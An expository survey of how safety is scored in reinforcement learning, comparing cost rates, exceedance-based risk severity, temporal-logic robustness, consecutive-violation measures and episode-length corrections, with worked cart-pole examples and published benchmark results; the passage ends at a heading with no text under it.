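Research on safe reinforcement learning mostly kept the measure of how long a policy spends past its margin and dropped the measure of how far past it goes. In 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots have to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without entering hazardous areas or hitting things. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei gave every unsafe step a cost of 1 and every other step a cost of 0. One of their main measures was the "cost rate", the total cost over all of training divided by the total number of steps.

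The cost rate is an exposure, so it is the height of the exposure curve at one limit, whereas risk severity is the area under the curve beyond that limit. Ray and colleagues defended the cost rate by arguing that a lower rate means fewer unsafe things happened. The rate also lets researchers roughly compare training runs of different lengths. Ray and colleagues preferred to include all costs, not only those above a budget, because equal totals usually carry equal risk.

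They admitted that a training run that swings between very safe and very unsafe can have the same cost rate as a steady one, even though the steady one is clearly preferable. Risk severity has the same weakness because any average over steps has it.

Dropping the depth was a choice of settings that the software didn't require. Safety Gym's code, in the file *engine.py*, includes a cost for knocking a vase that rises by 1 for each metre per second of the vase's speed. But a setting called "constrain_indicator", on by default, turns every step's cost into 1 or 0.

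Safety Gym depends on software that lost its support after 2021, and researchers now use a successor, which Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Safety-Gymnasium*. According to its documentation, a robot inside a circular hazard incurs a cost proportional to the hazard's radius minus the robot's distance from the centre. In a hazard with a radius of 0.3, a robot at 0.05 from the centre therefore incurs five times the cost of one at 0.25. This cost is an exceedance, with the margin at the edge of the circle. However, the *base task* documentation lists the same setting as before, again on by default, so a user who keeps the default gets a cost of 1 at both distances. A researcher who switches the setting off and averages the cost over the steps gets something very close to risk severity.

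Other costs in the successor don't record how far a policy goes past the limit. In one task, a robot hand catches a ball while keeping a finger joint within 10° of its centre position. The joint can physically move 20° either way, but the cost is 1 whether the joint is at 10.1° or 20°.

The speed-limit tasks have the same gap. Ji and colleagues trained an ant-like robot with PPO, a standard learning method that ignores costs. The robot broke its speed limit on about 944 steps per episode. The cost would be the same whether it was 1% over the limit or moving at twice the limit.

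Some libraries apply a yes-or-no test even earlier, before they compute the cost. In MASA, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, the cost depends only on labels attached to the state, such as "past 9°", according to its *Cost Function* page. To measure depth, a user could attach a label for each degree from "past 7°" to "past 11°" and assign a cost of 1 to each. The total cost would then rise in steps as the pole leans further, and its average would approximate the area under the exposure curve with strips 1° wide.

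### Moving the margin

Critics of risk severity can point out that its margin is arbitrary and that moving it can reverse the ranking of the example policies. The table gives each policy's scores for five margins.

| Margin | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5.045° | 8.5° | 5.3° |
| 5° | 0.045° | 3.5° | 0.30° |
| 7° | 0.025° | 1.5° | 0.20° |
| 8.4° | 0.011° | 0.10° | 0.13° |
| 9° | 0.005° | 0° | 0.10° |

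Between a margin of 7° and one of 9°, B goes from worst to best. Nothing about the policies has changed.

Part of the answer is that the order in the table breaks down only as the margin approaches the unsafe threshold. A margin of 9° leaves no room for near misses, which are the reason for having a margin.

Setting the margin too low causes a different problem. With no margin, severity is the average lean, and A and C look almost the same because ordinary leaning at 5° outweighs the few dangerous steps in the average. Ray and colleagues make the related point that safety requirements in general are usually satisfied at some level, and reducing the quantity further doesn't make the system meaningfully safer. If the pole is as safe at 2° as at 5°, the score shouldn't distinguish them, and a margin prevents it from doing so.

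The exposure curve shows how sensitive a severity score is to the choice of margin. Raising the margin slightly removes a thin strip from the left of the area under the curve, and the height of that strip is the exposure at the margin. Moving the margin from 7° to 7.1° lowers B's severity by 0.1° but C's by only 0.005°. If a paper reports exposure alongside severity, readers can estimate the severity at a slightly different margin. Calculating the effect of a larger change requires the recorded angles but no new episodes.

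A count also depends on a chosen limit, which is often arbitrary. According to the *Safe Velocity* page of the Safety-Gymnasium documentation, each speed limit is half the top speed that a PPO policy reached after a million training steps. No property of the robot or its surroundings makes that speed dangerous. The limits also changed between versions of the software.

| Robot | Earlier speed limit | Current speed limit |
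|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.373 | 0.740 |
| Swimmer | 0.048 | 0.228 |
| Humanoid | 2.348 | 1.415 |

The hopper's limit doubled, the swimmer's rose almost fivefold and the humanoid's fell by 40%. A humanoid running at a steady speed of 2 was safe under the old limit but unsafe at every step under the new one.

Risk severity would have changed as well, but without a jump for policies near the limit. A pole that leans at 7.1° throughout has a severity of 0.1°, and one that leans at 6.9° has a severity of zero. The unsafe-episode rate, by contrast, is 100% for a pole that leans at 9.1° and zero for one that leans at 8.9°. An arbitrary limit matters less when small differences around it produce small differences in the score. However, the order of B and C still depends on where the margin is.

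### When harm isn't proportional to depth

Averaging gives five steps at 8° the same score as one step at 12°, which is correct for the hinge that wears in proportion to the lean. It looks wrong for most other purposes, because a pole can recover from 8° but the episode ends once it passes 12°.

Many harms more than double when the exceedance doubles. The energy in a collision, for instance, grows with the square of the speed. A tester can account for this by raising each exceedance to a power greater than one before averaging.

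| Average of | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceedance | 0.025 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| Exceedance squared | 0.06 | 2.3 | 0.80 |
| Exceedance cubed | 0.16 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Exceedance to the fourth power | 0.39 | 5.1 | 12.8 |

B remains the worst unless harm grows as a power of the exceedance slightly above 3, at which point C overtakes it. The ranking is therefore less fragile than one would expect from the objection, at least for these three policies. A policy that went further past its margin than C would overtake B at a lower power.

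The general version uses the exposure curve again. If h(u) is the harm per step at angle u, starting from zero at the margin, and w(u) is how fast that harm grows with the angle, then

average harm per step = ∫ w(u) E(u) du

Risk severity is the case where w is 1 everywhere. Making w larger at higher angles gives more weight to deep violations. If all the harm occurs in one jump at 9°, the integral reduces to the exposure past 9°, the kind of measure Safety Gym used.

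A's curve is never above C's, so A also does no more harm than C on average under any scale on which harm stays the same or increases as the angle grows.

For B and C, somebody does have to choose w. A team with good data on wear or injuries can choose well, but its scores will be hard to compare with those of a team that chose differently. The plain average has the advantage that everyone calculates it the same way. Whatever the choice of w, averaging can't represent harm that can happen only once. A spilled glass doesn't spill further at the next step, but adding up harm step by step counts the spill repeatedly.

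### Comparing degrees with metres

Risk severity has units, unlike a count, so averaging a score in degrees with one in centimetres is meaningless. One remedy is to divide each score by a quantity in the same unit.

For each Safety Gym task, Ray and colleagues trained a reference policy using PPO with no safety constraint, then divided the other methods' results by its results. Over all 18 tasks with constraints, PPO with an adjustable penalty on unsafe steps had a cost rate of 0.245 on this scale. It was therefore unsafe about a quarter as often as the reference policy, but it also collected only 0.24 of the return.

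A scale like this depends on how badly the reference policy behaves. Ray and colleagues also measured how far each method's average cost went over its limit, divided by how far the reference went over. Suppose a method is 5 over the limit in two tasks, and the reference is 50 over in one and 1 over in the other. The method scores 0.1 and 5, so the second task dominates the average even though the method exceeded the limit by the same amount in both. The formula includes a minimum divisor of one millionth for cases where the reference barely exceeds the limit or stays within it.

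Ji and colleagues instead divided by the cost limit, which was 25 in their experiments. A value above 1 means the policy exceeded the cost limit, and the ant that broke its speed limit on 944 steps scores about 38. This scale depends on the cost limit but doesn't change when someone trains a better reference policy.

The natural divisor for risk severity is the gap between the margin and the unsafe threshold. The gap is 2° for the pole, so B scores 0.75, C scores 0.10 and A scores 0.0125. A policy that held the pole at 9° would score 1. The same calculation works for Hao's robot arm, whose margin is 8 cm from a pillar and whose threshold is contact. An arm that stayed 2 cm from the pillar throughout would be 6 cm past the margin, so it would score 6/8, which is also 0.75. The two scores have the same scale, but an engineer still has to decide whether being half a degree from the 9° threshold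 is as bad as being 2 cm from a pillar.

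## The case for the worst moment and for the longest violation

An average over the steps is a poor measure of harm that can happen only once, like the spilled glass, or harm that depends on how long a violation lasts without a break. A motor may survive a short, heavy overload but burn out under a lighter one that never lets it cool. Researchers have therefore proposed scoring an episode by its most dangerous instant or by its longest unbroken violation.

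### Distance from the limit at the worst step

Engineers who score the worst instant often start from a requirement written in signal temporal logic. This formal language joins inequalities, such as "the angle is below 9°", with words such as "and", "not", "always" and "eventually". A requirement can therefore cover a whole episode, as in "the angle is always below 9°".

An episode either meets such a requirement or doesn't, but this verdict omits how close the result was. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) plots two signals that both obey the rule "after dropping below −10, rise above 10 within two time units". One obeys it comfortably, while the other obeys it so narrowly that a little added noise makes it fail. The paper defines a signal's robustness as the largest disturbance it can tolerate before the verdict changes.

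To calculate it, replace each inequality with a signed distance from the limit. At 5° the pole is 4° inside a 9° limit, so the distance is 4°, and at 11° it is −2°. "And" takes the smaller of two distances, "or" takes the larger, and "not" flips the sign. "Always" is a long chain of "ands", one for each step, so

robustness of "always below 9°" = min over t of (9° − |θ_t|)

A positive score shows how close the pole came to the limit, and a negative score shows the farthest it went past it. For more complicated requirements, this calculation can understate the tolerance but never overstates it. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, gave the version for signal temporal logic that most later work uses.

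| Policy | Robustness in the worst episode | Mean robustness over ten episodes |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5° | 3.55° |
| B | 0.5° | 0.5° |
| C | −2° | 3.4° |

The two columns rank the policies in nearly opposite ways. B is the safest by its worst episode, as it was by the unsafe-episode rate. But it is the least safe by its mean, followed by C and then A, the same order that risk severity gives. A tester who scores each episode by its worst moment therefore still has to decide how to combine those scores into one for the policy.

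### Reasons to prefer the minimum

Safe steps can dilute an average but not a minimum. If C's bad episode had continued for another 90 steps at 5°, its risk severity would have fallen from 2° to 0.2°, but its robustness would still be −2°.

The minimum also guarantees that if an episode has a robustness of 0.5°, any episode whose angles differ from it by less than 0.5° at every step gets the same verdict. Fainekos and Pappas used this to reason about what happens between measurements. A simulator records the angle only at intervals, so the pole could cross 9° and come back between recordings. If the pole can't move more than 0.5° from its recorded angles in those intervals, B never crosses the limit.

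Another advantage is that changing the limit can't reorder the policies. Lowering it from 9° to 8° takes 1° off every score in the table and makes B fail, but the order in each column stays the same. Under risk severity, changing the limit can reorder the policies, as B's change of rank showed.

The worst-moment view is still in use. *IF-CPS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which traces a controller's failures back to its training data, scores an episode by its largest violation of any constraint at any step. It counts the episode as safe only if that score is zero or less. One of its test tasks is the cart and pole, with limits on both the pole's angle and the cart's position, so the score would also catch a cart that drifts off the track. But which violation is largest depends on the units chosen for each.

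Li and colleagues used a different score to trace violations to the training data. Their score sums a smoothed version of the violation at each step, and it approaches the total exceedance as the smoothing decreases. Their method needs a score that varies smoothly with small changes in the controller, and the largest violation doesn't always vary smoothly.

### One bad reading, or five

The minimum depends on a single step, and the reading at that step may be wrong. If a faulty sensor reads 11° once in a 500-step episode that otherwise stays at 5°, the robustness is −2°, the same as in C's bad episode. Risk severity would rise by only 0.008°. The guarantee doesn't help, because it covers only disturbances smaller than the score, and the glitch is larger.

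Robustness also doesn't reflect duration. Donzé and Maler showed this with a requirement that a signal become positive at some time within an interval. One signal was positive for much of the interval, another had a short spike, and a third became positive just before the deadline. All three had the same peak and therefore the same robustness. Likewise, violations lasting one step at 11° and five steps at 11° both score −2°.

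*Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) also criticises using the minimum to improve a controller. An optimisation program changes the controller slightly and checks whether the score rises. If the score depends only on the worst instant, improving any other part of the episode doesn't raise it.

### Averages that keep the sign

Averaging the signed distances can hide a violation. In A's bad episode, the pole was 4° inside the limit for nine steps and 0.5° outside it for one, so the average is 3.55°, which is positive even though the pole crossed the limit. Mehdipour and colleagues report that an earlier averaged score had this fault, and that its designers had to impose extra constraints to make sure a positive score meant success.

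Their own score avoids the problem by treating failed and successful episodes differently. If the pole passes the limit at any time, the score averages only the violations and counts every safe step as zero:

score = (1/T) Σ min(0, 9° − |θ_t|)

This is risk severity with the sign reversed and the margin set at 9°. A's bad episode scores −0.05° and C's scores −1°. The published version first scales all signals to lie between −1 and 1. People who started from the worst moment arrived at nearly the same formula seven years before Lim and colleagues.

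If the pole never passes the limit, the score is based on a geometric mean. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019), the same researchers' version for separate time steps, adds 1 to each scaled distance, multiplies the results, takes the T-th root and subtracts 1. The researchers wanted a single near miss to lower the score, and it lowers a geometric mean more than an ordinary one.

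For the pole, the effect is small. In an episode with nine steps at 5° and one at 8.9°, with angles scaled by 12°, the geometric version gives the equivalent of 3.58°, compared with 3.61° for an ordinary average and 0.1° for standard robustness. The near miss barely affects the geometric score. Its sign is still reliable, but its size no longer shows how large a disturbance the policy could tolerate.

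*Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) offers a compromise for requirements that allow some bad steps. For a rule such as "stay below 9° for at least nine steps out of ten", the score is the ninth-largest distance instead of the smallest. A's bad episode scores 4° because the rule allows its one bad step, while C's still scores −2°. A single faulty reading can no longer decide the result, but someone has to choose how many bad steps to allow.

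Researchers haven't settled on one version of the score. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) compares the standard minimum with several alternatives, including "duration" and "duration-severity" scores.

### Scoring a racing game by robustness

*ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) applies robustness to the case where a regulator can watch a robot but can't inspect its software. The regulator writes each safety rule in signal temporal logic, runs the policy many times and summarises the robustness scores in three ways: the average over all episodes, the worst episode's score, and the average over episodes that broke the rule. The designers then change the reward, retrain the policy and submit it again.

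One test used a policy that drives in the video game *Mario Kart*. The car had to stay below 90 km/h, return to the track within 60 steps of leaving it, and wait until a sharp turn was nearly over before accelerating. The table gives the results for 100 episodes before and after retraining.

| Rule | Episodes that obeyed it | Average robustness | Worst episode | Average of violating episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
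| Speed limit | 30% → 83% | −0.13 → 10.08 | −12 → −10 | −11.45 → −5.25 |
| Stay on track | 8% → 99% | −17.4 → 0.8 | −19 → −19 | −19 → −19 |
| Wait to accelerate | 87% → 95% | −0.06 → 0.55 | −2.14 → −2.14 | −1.56 → −2.13 |

The worst episode's score is a poor guide to progress on the track rule. After retraining, failures fell from 92 episodes to one, but the worst score stayed at −19.

The track scores also contain less information than they seem to, because the rule checks only whether the surface under the car is track, not how far the car strayed. The average score over violating episodes equals the worst score, so every episode that broke the rule must have scored exactly −19, and robustness here amounts to a count of failures on a different scale.

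When an average includes safe episodes at their full value, slow episodes can cancel out fast ones, as they did with the speed rule. Before retraining, 70% of the episodes broke the limit, by an average of 11.45 km/h, yet the overall average was −0.13 km/h, almost exactly at the limit. The other 30% must therefore have averaged about 26 km/h below it. Risk severity doesn't have this problem because it counts safe steps as zero.

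(*ROVER*'s formula for the overall score is a sum, but the results only make sense as averages. On the track rule, for example, 92 scores of −19 would add up to −1,748.)

On the acceleration rule, the average over violating episodes got worse even though the policy improved. Violations fell from 13 to 5, but the remaining ones were nearly all as bad as the worst. Sakano and colleagues suggest comparing this average with the worst episode. If the worst is far lower, the policy has rare but severe failures, and the regulator should look for the conditions that cause them. This is a sensible use of the minimum, but adding episodes can only lower it, so policies should be compared over the same number of episodes.

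### The longest unbroken violation

In 2010, Donzé and Maler had already proposed a way to include duration. Their "time robustness" measures how far events could shift in time before the verdict changes. For a broken rule such as "always below 9°", it equals minus the length of the longest violation. They also combined time robustness with depth by measuring how long the signal stays past each possible limit. C's pole is past both 9° and 10° for five steps, while A's is past 9° for one step and never reaches 10°.

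*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) bases its measure of safety during training on the number of consecutive unsafe steps. The paper compares two paths that spend a similar total number of steps in a forbidden region. One path stays inside for eight steps in a row, while the other never stays for more than three. The cost rate used in Safety Gym, which is the share of unsafe steps, is almost the same for both paths. Eckel and colleagues argue that the longer stay is more harmful and also less useful for learning, because the policy can learn where the boundary is from brief crossings.

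They call the measure expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a part of the training to assess, such as the last third.
2. In each episode, find the longest run of consecutive steps with a cost, and divide it by the length of the episode.
3. Training usually collects episodes in batches between updates to the policy. For each batch, keep the highest value.
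4. Keep only a chosen share of the batch values, starting from the highest. The tests on Safety-Gymnasium tasks kept the top tenth.
5. Average the values that remain.

A score of 0.5 therefore means that, in the worst episodes, the policy spent half its time in one unbroken violation.

EMCC measures training, but the same calculation works for finished policies. The table assigns a cost of 1 to every step past the limit and keeps all the batch values at the fourth step.

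| Policy | Longest run past 9° | EMCC at 9°, one batch of ten episodes | EMCC at 9°, ten batches of one | EMCC at 7°, one batch of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 step | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 steps | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 5 steps | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

At the 9° limit, EMCC separates A from C, which the unsafe-episode rate does not. B gets a perfect score at 9° and the worst possible score at 7°, so the choice of limit matters as much for EMCC as it does for risk severity.

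Larger batches also tend to give higher scores, because the worst of ten episodes is usually worse than a single episode. Grouping the same ten episodes differently changes the scores of A and C tenfold. Keeping only the top tenth of the values removes this difference here, but only because each policy has one bad episode in ten.

EMCC is also sensitive to noise. If the pole leans at 9.1° for all ten steps, the score is 1. If the sixth reading is just 0.2° lower, at 8.9°, the longest run is five steps and the score falls to 0.5. The depth of the violation has no effect, so ten steps at 11.9° also score 1.

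### Five algorithms and a forbidden circle

Eckel and colleagues tested five learning algorithms on Circle2D, a task they designed. An agent starts to the right of a circular forbidden region and earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre. Each step in the region has a cost of 1, and an episode lasts up to 50 steps. The agent can approach the centre legally through a corridor on the left, but it has to go round the circle to find it. The hardest version, Circle2D-3, also has dead ends cut into the region. The cost limit was an average of 5 per episode. The results are averages over three training runs with different random seeds.

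| Algorithm | EMCC, first third of training | EMCC, last third | Cost rate over all training | Cost per episode after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lag | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 9.00 |
| CPO | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 8.28 |
| SAC-Lag | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 6.29 |
| SAC-LB | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0 |
| WCSAC | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Eckel and colleagues compared CPO, which tries to respect the cost limit at each update, with WCSAC, which concentrates on the episodes with the highest costs. Both had a cost rate of 0.11, but in the last third of training CPO scored 0.20 and WCSAC 0.50. They concluded that CPO explored more safely, which the cost rate had not shown.

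The gap is large, and it is more convincing because CPO collected ten episodes per batch and WCSAC only one, which should have raised CPO's score. But the cost rate covers all of training, while the EMCC scores cover only the last third, so the two measures aren't directly comparable. The two EMCC scores were much closer in the first third. Three seeds are also too few to show much about how the numbers would vary.

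The ranking reverses for the finished policies. CPO's policy had an average cost of 8.28, well over the limit of 5, while WCSAC's had almost none. This is consistent with the EMCC scores, because an algorithm can commit long violations during training and still produce a safe policy. A low EMCC during training is therefore no reason to deploy the resulting policy.

TRPO-Lag, which adds an adjustable penalty for cost to a standard learning method, shows how EMCC can fail. It had the lowest EMCC in the last third by driving straight through the forbidden region in every episode. The shortest route across took about nine steps, and nine out of 50 is 0.18, almost exactly its score. An agent that took a longer route through the region would have scored worse, as would one that usually stayed out but sometimes got stuck inside.

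This behaviour was, however, visible in the cost rate, where TRPO-Lag's was the highest of the five. Eckel and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend reading EMCC alongside the cost per episode. If EMCC is low and steady while the cost stays above its limit, the algorithm has probably stopped exploring and settled on an unsafe policy.

The case is less clear-cut in a Safety-Gymnasium task where a robot circles inside a boundary. SAC-Lag was unsafe on 33% of its training steps and TRPO-Lag on 17%, but in the last third of training SAC-Lag's EMCC was 0.21 and TRPO-Lag's was 0.58. Eckel and colleagues count this as a success for their measure because SAC-Lag's violations were shorter. They may be right for a robot that overheats, but SAC-Lag would have done about twice the damage to a robot whose parts wear a little on every unsafe step.

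The measure has a clearer advantage when episodes end early. In a task with a hopping robot, TRPO-Lag had a lower cost per episode than SAC-LB early in training, partly because its episodes were much shorter. Dividing each run by its episode's length corrected for this and gave TRPO-Lag the higher score, 0.85 against SAC-LB's 0.76.

### Separate limits for depth and duration

Unlike EMCC, two robotics papers from late 2026 set separate limits on how deep a violation may be and how long it may last.

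*SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) measured contact forces while simulated robot arms turned on a stove and placed a pot on it. The paper first set the limit at 140 newtons, following a safety specification for robots that work beside people. The policy OpenVLA-OFT exceeded this limit in 42 of its 49 successful episodes, and the policy π0.5 did so in 47 of 50. Every violation happened while a finger pressed the stove's button. Most were brief, but a few were long, hard presses.

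They then wrote a two-part rule that required the force to stay below 280 newtons at all times and to drop back within half a second whenever it rose above 140. OpenVLA-OFT broke this rule in 15 episodes and π0.5 in 12. Sustained presses caused 14 of the 15 and 9 of the 12, and single-step spikes caused the rest. π0.5 had the higher failure rate under the simple limit, at 94% against 86%, but the lower one under the two-part rule, at 24% against 31%. With about 50 episodes each, neither difference is large enough to show which policy is safer, but the choice of rule clearly affects the result.

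Deng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Triggered Search*, added a limit on the total. In one of their tasks, a disc has to move from one room to another without pushing into the walls. The simulator stops the disc from passing through a wall but lets it slide along, so a policy can reach the goal by scraping its way there. Their test therefore looks at where each command would have taken the disc. It marks an episode as unsafe if any of these happens:

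- a single step goes more than 0.501 pixels into a wall
- the depth added by all the steps comes to more than 1.001 pixels
- the disc pushes into a wall for three consecutive steps.

Each limit can be broken without breaking the other two. One push of 0.6 pixels breaks only the limit on the worst moment, three separate pushes of 0.4 pixels break only the limit on the total, and three consecutive pushes of 0.01 pixels break only the limit on duration.

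A further experiment suggests that the rule detects real dependence on the walls. A policy with no safety search reached the goal in 67.7% of episodes, but it both reached the goal and passed the test in only 38.0%. When Deng and colleagues changed the simulator so that the disc stopped at its first contact with a wall, the policy reached the goal in 39.0% of episodes, close to the 38.0% found with the test.

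The drawback is that someone has to choose three limits, and the result is again a yes or a no. Deng and colleagues used the three-part rule for this task only. In their other four tasks, which include a robot arm and a maze, they judged each episode by its greatest depth alone.

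## How episode length, task return and opportunity affect a comparison

A policy can get a good safety score because it failed early or did very little. A pole-balancing policy that drops the pole after 40 steps has less time to do anything else dangerous than one that balances it for 500, and a robot that never picks up a glass has no chance to drop it. To correct for this, researchers compare policies only at equal performance, or divide the score by time or by the number of chances the policy had to go wrong.

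### The cart-and-pole results

Lim and colleagues compared policies at equal performance. Their method runs an imperfect policy that stays within safe states to collect experience. From that experience, it estimates the long-term reward of each action, with a penalty for departing from that policy's actions. It then builds a new policy that favors actions with high estimates while staying close to the old one.

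They tested the method in six settings. In two, the policy chose only whether to push left or right, and in the other four it also chose the force. In three of the six settings, the starting policy imitated a hand-designed controller and kept collecting experience. In the other three, the method had only a fixed set of recorded safe episodes. The four settings with a choice of force also differed in how the starting policy randomised its pushes.

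They compared the new method with DQN, CQL, BCQ and IQL in every setting, and with TD3+BC and BEAR in the four settings that allow a choice of force. DQN is the standard way to learn action values with a neural network, and the other five add safeguards against relying on actions that the data don't cover. All six learned from the same starting policies as the new method. None uses a cost signal, so the experiment compares ways of learning from safe data and doesn't show how the new method would compare with algorithms such as CPO, which train against a cost limit.

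Lim and colleagues ran everything with five random seeds. They took results every 100 episodes during training, sorted these checkpoints into bins by return, and averaged each algorithm's safety scores within each bin. The results were:

- **Maximum angle:** The new method had a lower average maximum than the others at most levels of return, and the lowest at a return of 500 in all six settings.
- **Risk severity:** It was low at every level of return, and its advantage was largest where returns were low.
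- **Unsafe-episode rate:** It was lower than the others' at most levels of return, and the lowest near 500 in almost every setting.

In the last two settings, where the policy chose the force and learned only from recorded episodes, the method looked safe but earned low returns. Lim and colleagues call it overly conservative there and attribute this to poor imitation of the safe policy. CQL had the same problem in three other settings, where it kept angles small but earned poor returns.

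Lim and colleagues report the results only as curves, so readers can't tell whether a typical difference in severity is 0.01° or 1°. They chose both the 7° and the 9° lines and didn't test others. They also don't give the number of checkpoints in each bin, so a bin near 500 might contain a single lucky checkpoint from an algorithm that usually fails. They credit the method with preventing "high-variance behaviors", but they don't report how much severity varies between episodes. The shaded bands on their graphs show the spread between seeds, not between episodes.

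### Why low returns are hard to interpret

Some policies are safe but useless, so it is sensible to compare policies with matched returns. In most tasks, this shows which of two equally productive policies is safer. On the cart and pole, the return is the length of the episode, so matching on return also matches episode length.

An episode shorter than 500 steps can end in only two ways. Either the pole passed 12°, in which case it also passed 9° and the episode is unsafe, or the cart ran off the track. This limits what a low-return bin can show. If a checkpoint's average return is R, at most R/500 of its episodes can have lasted the full 500 steps, so

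share of episodes that ended early ≥ 1 − R/500

At an average return of 100, at least 80% of the episodes ended early. Suppose one algorithm has an unsafe-episode rate of 90% in this bin and another has 40%. At least 40% of the second algorithm's episodes must then have ended with the cart off the track, a failure that the measure doesn't count. The second algorithm failed about as often as the first.

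The same reasoning applies to the maximum angle. At a return of 100, if every early ending were a fallen pole, the average maximum would be at least 80% of 12°, or 9.6°. A lower average means some carts ran off the track. Higher returns allow fewer falls, which helps explain why Lim and colleagues found that every algorithm's maximum angle shrank as its return rose.

The word "conservative" therefore fits the two low-return settings poorly, because a cautious policy that kept the pole upright in the middle of the track would score 500. If the pole stayed upright in those short episodes, the cart must have left the track.

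The top bin is much more informative. When every episode lasts 500 steps, no pole has fallen, no cart has left the track, and all the severities have the same denominator. In an unsafe episode in this bin, the pole passed 9° but recovered. This bin also matters most to anyone choosing a policy to use, and the new method did well there. Its advantage at low returns is weaker evidence because it may partly reflect how the episodes failed.

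### Dividing by the length of the episode

Risk severity divides the total exceedance by the number of steps the episode actually lasted. This choice can reverse a ranking. Consider three more invented policies, each run for one episode:

- Policy D keeps the pole upright for 36 steps and then drops it, with the last four readings at 8°, 9°, 10.5° and 12.5°.
- Policy E has exactly the same fall, but after 396 steps.
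- Policy F lasts all 500 steps and leans at 8° for 100 of them. Otherwise it stays within the margin.

The falls in D and E each add up to 12° of exceedance, and F's leaning adds up to 100°.

| Calculation | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total exceedance | 12° | 12° | 100° |
| Divided by actual length | 0.30° | 0.03° | 0.20° |
| Divided by 500 | 0.024° | 0.024° | 0.20° |
| Divided by 500, with missing steps counted at 12° | 4.6° | 1.0° | 0.20° |

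Dividing by actual length makes E the safest and D the most dangerous, although they fell in the same way. The total makes F the worst, although only F never dropped the pole. Dividing by 500 keeps that order because it divides every total by the same number, though it would help when comparing tasks with different time limits. The last row treats a fallen pole as lying at 12° for the rest of the episode, and only this calculation makes F the safest and D the most dangerous.

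The right choice among these depends on the purpose. If the concern is wear on the hinge during operation, a fallen pole causes no further damage, so the episode's actual length is a reasonable divisor. If the fall itself is the harm, a score that improves when the episode stops is misleading. Counting the missing steps fixes this, but the result then depends mostly on when the pole fell, which the return already shows.

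Severity can be averaged over episodes or over steps. Suppose a policy has one 40-step episode like D's and one perfect episode of 500 steps. Averaging the two severities gives 0.15°, but dividing total exceedance by total steps gives 12/540, or about 0.02°. The first method gives both episodes equal weight despite their different lengths. Lim and colleagues define severity per episode, so short episodes that end in a fall weigh heavily whenever lengths vary within a bin.

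The unsafe-episode rate depends on length too, because a longer episode has more chances to cross the line. If a policy has a constant probability h of crossing at each step, the chance of an unsafe episode of T steps is

1 − (1 − h)^T

With a risk per step, h, of 0.1%, the unsafe-episode rate is 39% for 500-step episodes. A policy with twice the risk per step has a rate of 18% if its episodes last 100 steps. Testers can avoid this problem by comparing the probability of entering an unsafe state within the same number of steps, as long as episodes don't stop early for some other reason, such as a cart leaving the track.

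Correcting for length doesn't always settle a comparison. In the hopping-robot task described earlier, TRPO-Lag scored worse than SAC-LB early in training on the length-corrected measure that Eckel and colleagues used. But over all of training, TRPO-Lag was unsafe on 17% of steps and SAC-LB on 73%.

Eckel and colleagues also warn that an agent might learn to keep its cost low by ending episodes early. In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019), training an inverted pendulum to minimise its total cost could produce a policy that ends the episode, because no further cost accumulates after that. The suggested remedies are a penalty for ending early or a bonus for every step survived. The cart and pole's reward of 1 per step is such a bonus.

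### A driving score that rewarded stopping

The CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition that ranks self-driving programs in a simulator called CARLA, had the same flaw. A program's score on each route is the percentage of the route it completes, multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1. In version 2.0, each infraction multiplied this factor by a number below 1 that depended on its type.

Suppose a driving program's score is the percentage of the route it completes, multiplied by 0.7 for each infraction, and the program commits one infraction in every tenth of the route. If it finishes, it commits ten infractions and scores 100 × 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8. If it stops after 30% of the route, it commits three and scores 30 × 0.7³, or 10.3. Stopping early more than triples the score, even though the program commits infractions at the same rate.

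Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, showed that the metric encouraged this and proposed a change. The organisers acknowledged that participants were looking for the best moment to stop, and replaced the formula. The CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the new penalty factor as

P = 1 / (1 + Σ c × number of infractions)

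where the sum runs over the types of infraction and c is larger for the more serious ones. With c at 0.5, the program in the example scores 12.0 if it stops at 30% and 16.7 if it finishes. When infractions are evenly spaced, driving further always raises the new score.

The formula doesn't entirely remove the incentive to stop early. A program that has driven 90% of a route perfectly has 90 points. If it finished the route but caused one collision in the last 10%, its score would drop to 100/1.5, or about 67. A program that could recognise a difficult junction near the end would therefore still score higher by stopping before it.

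Penalties that don't account for distance can also mislead people who compare honest entries. On the competition's secret test routes, Zimmerlin and colleagues' program had an average penalty factor of 0.47, and a rival called CarLLaVA had 0.42, so theirs seems to have driven more safely. But it completed only 11.8% of the route on average, against 18.1% for CarLLaVA. If it had gone as far while committing infractions at the same rate, its factor would have fallen to about 0.31. (This is a rough estimate, because it applies the formula to averages over several routes.)

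On the long validation routes, driving further at a constant infraction rate could lower the official driving score, so *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses a normalised score there. It keeps the official score for two other sets of routes.

### Robots that never touch anything

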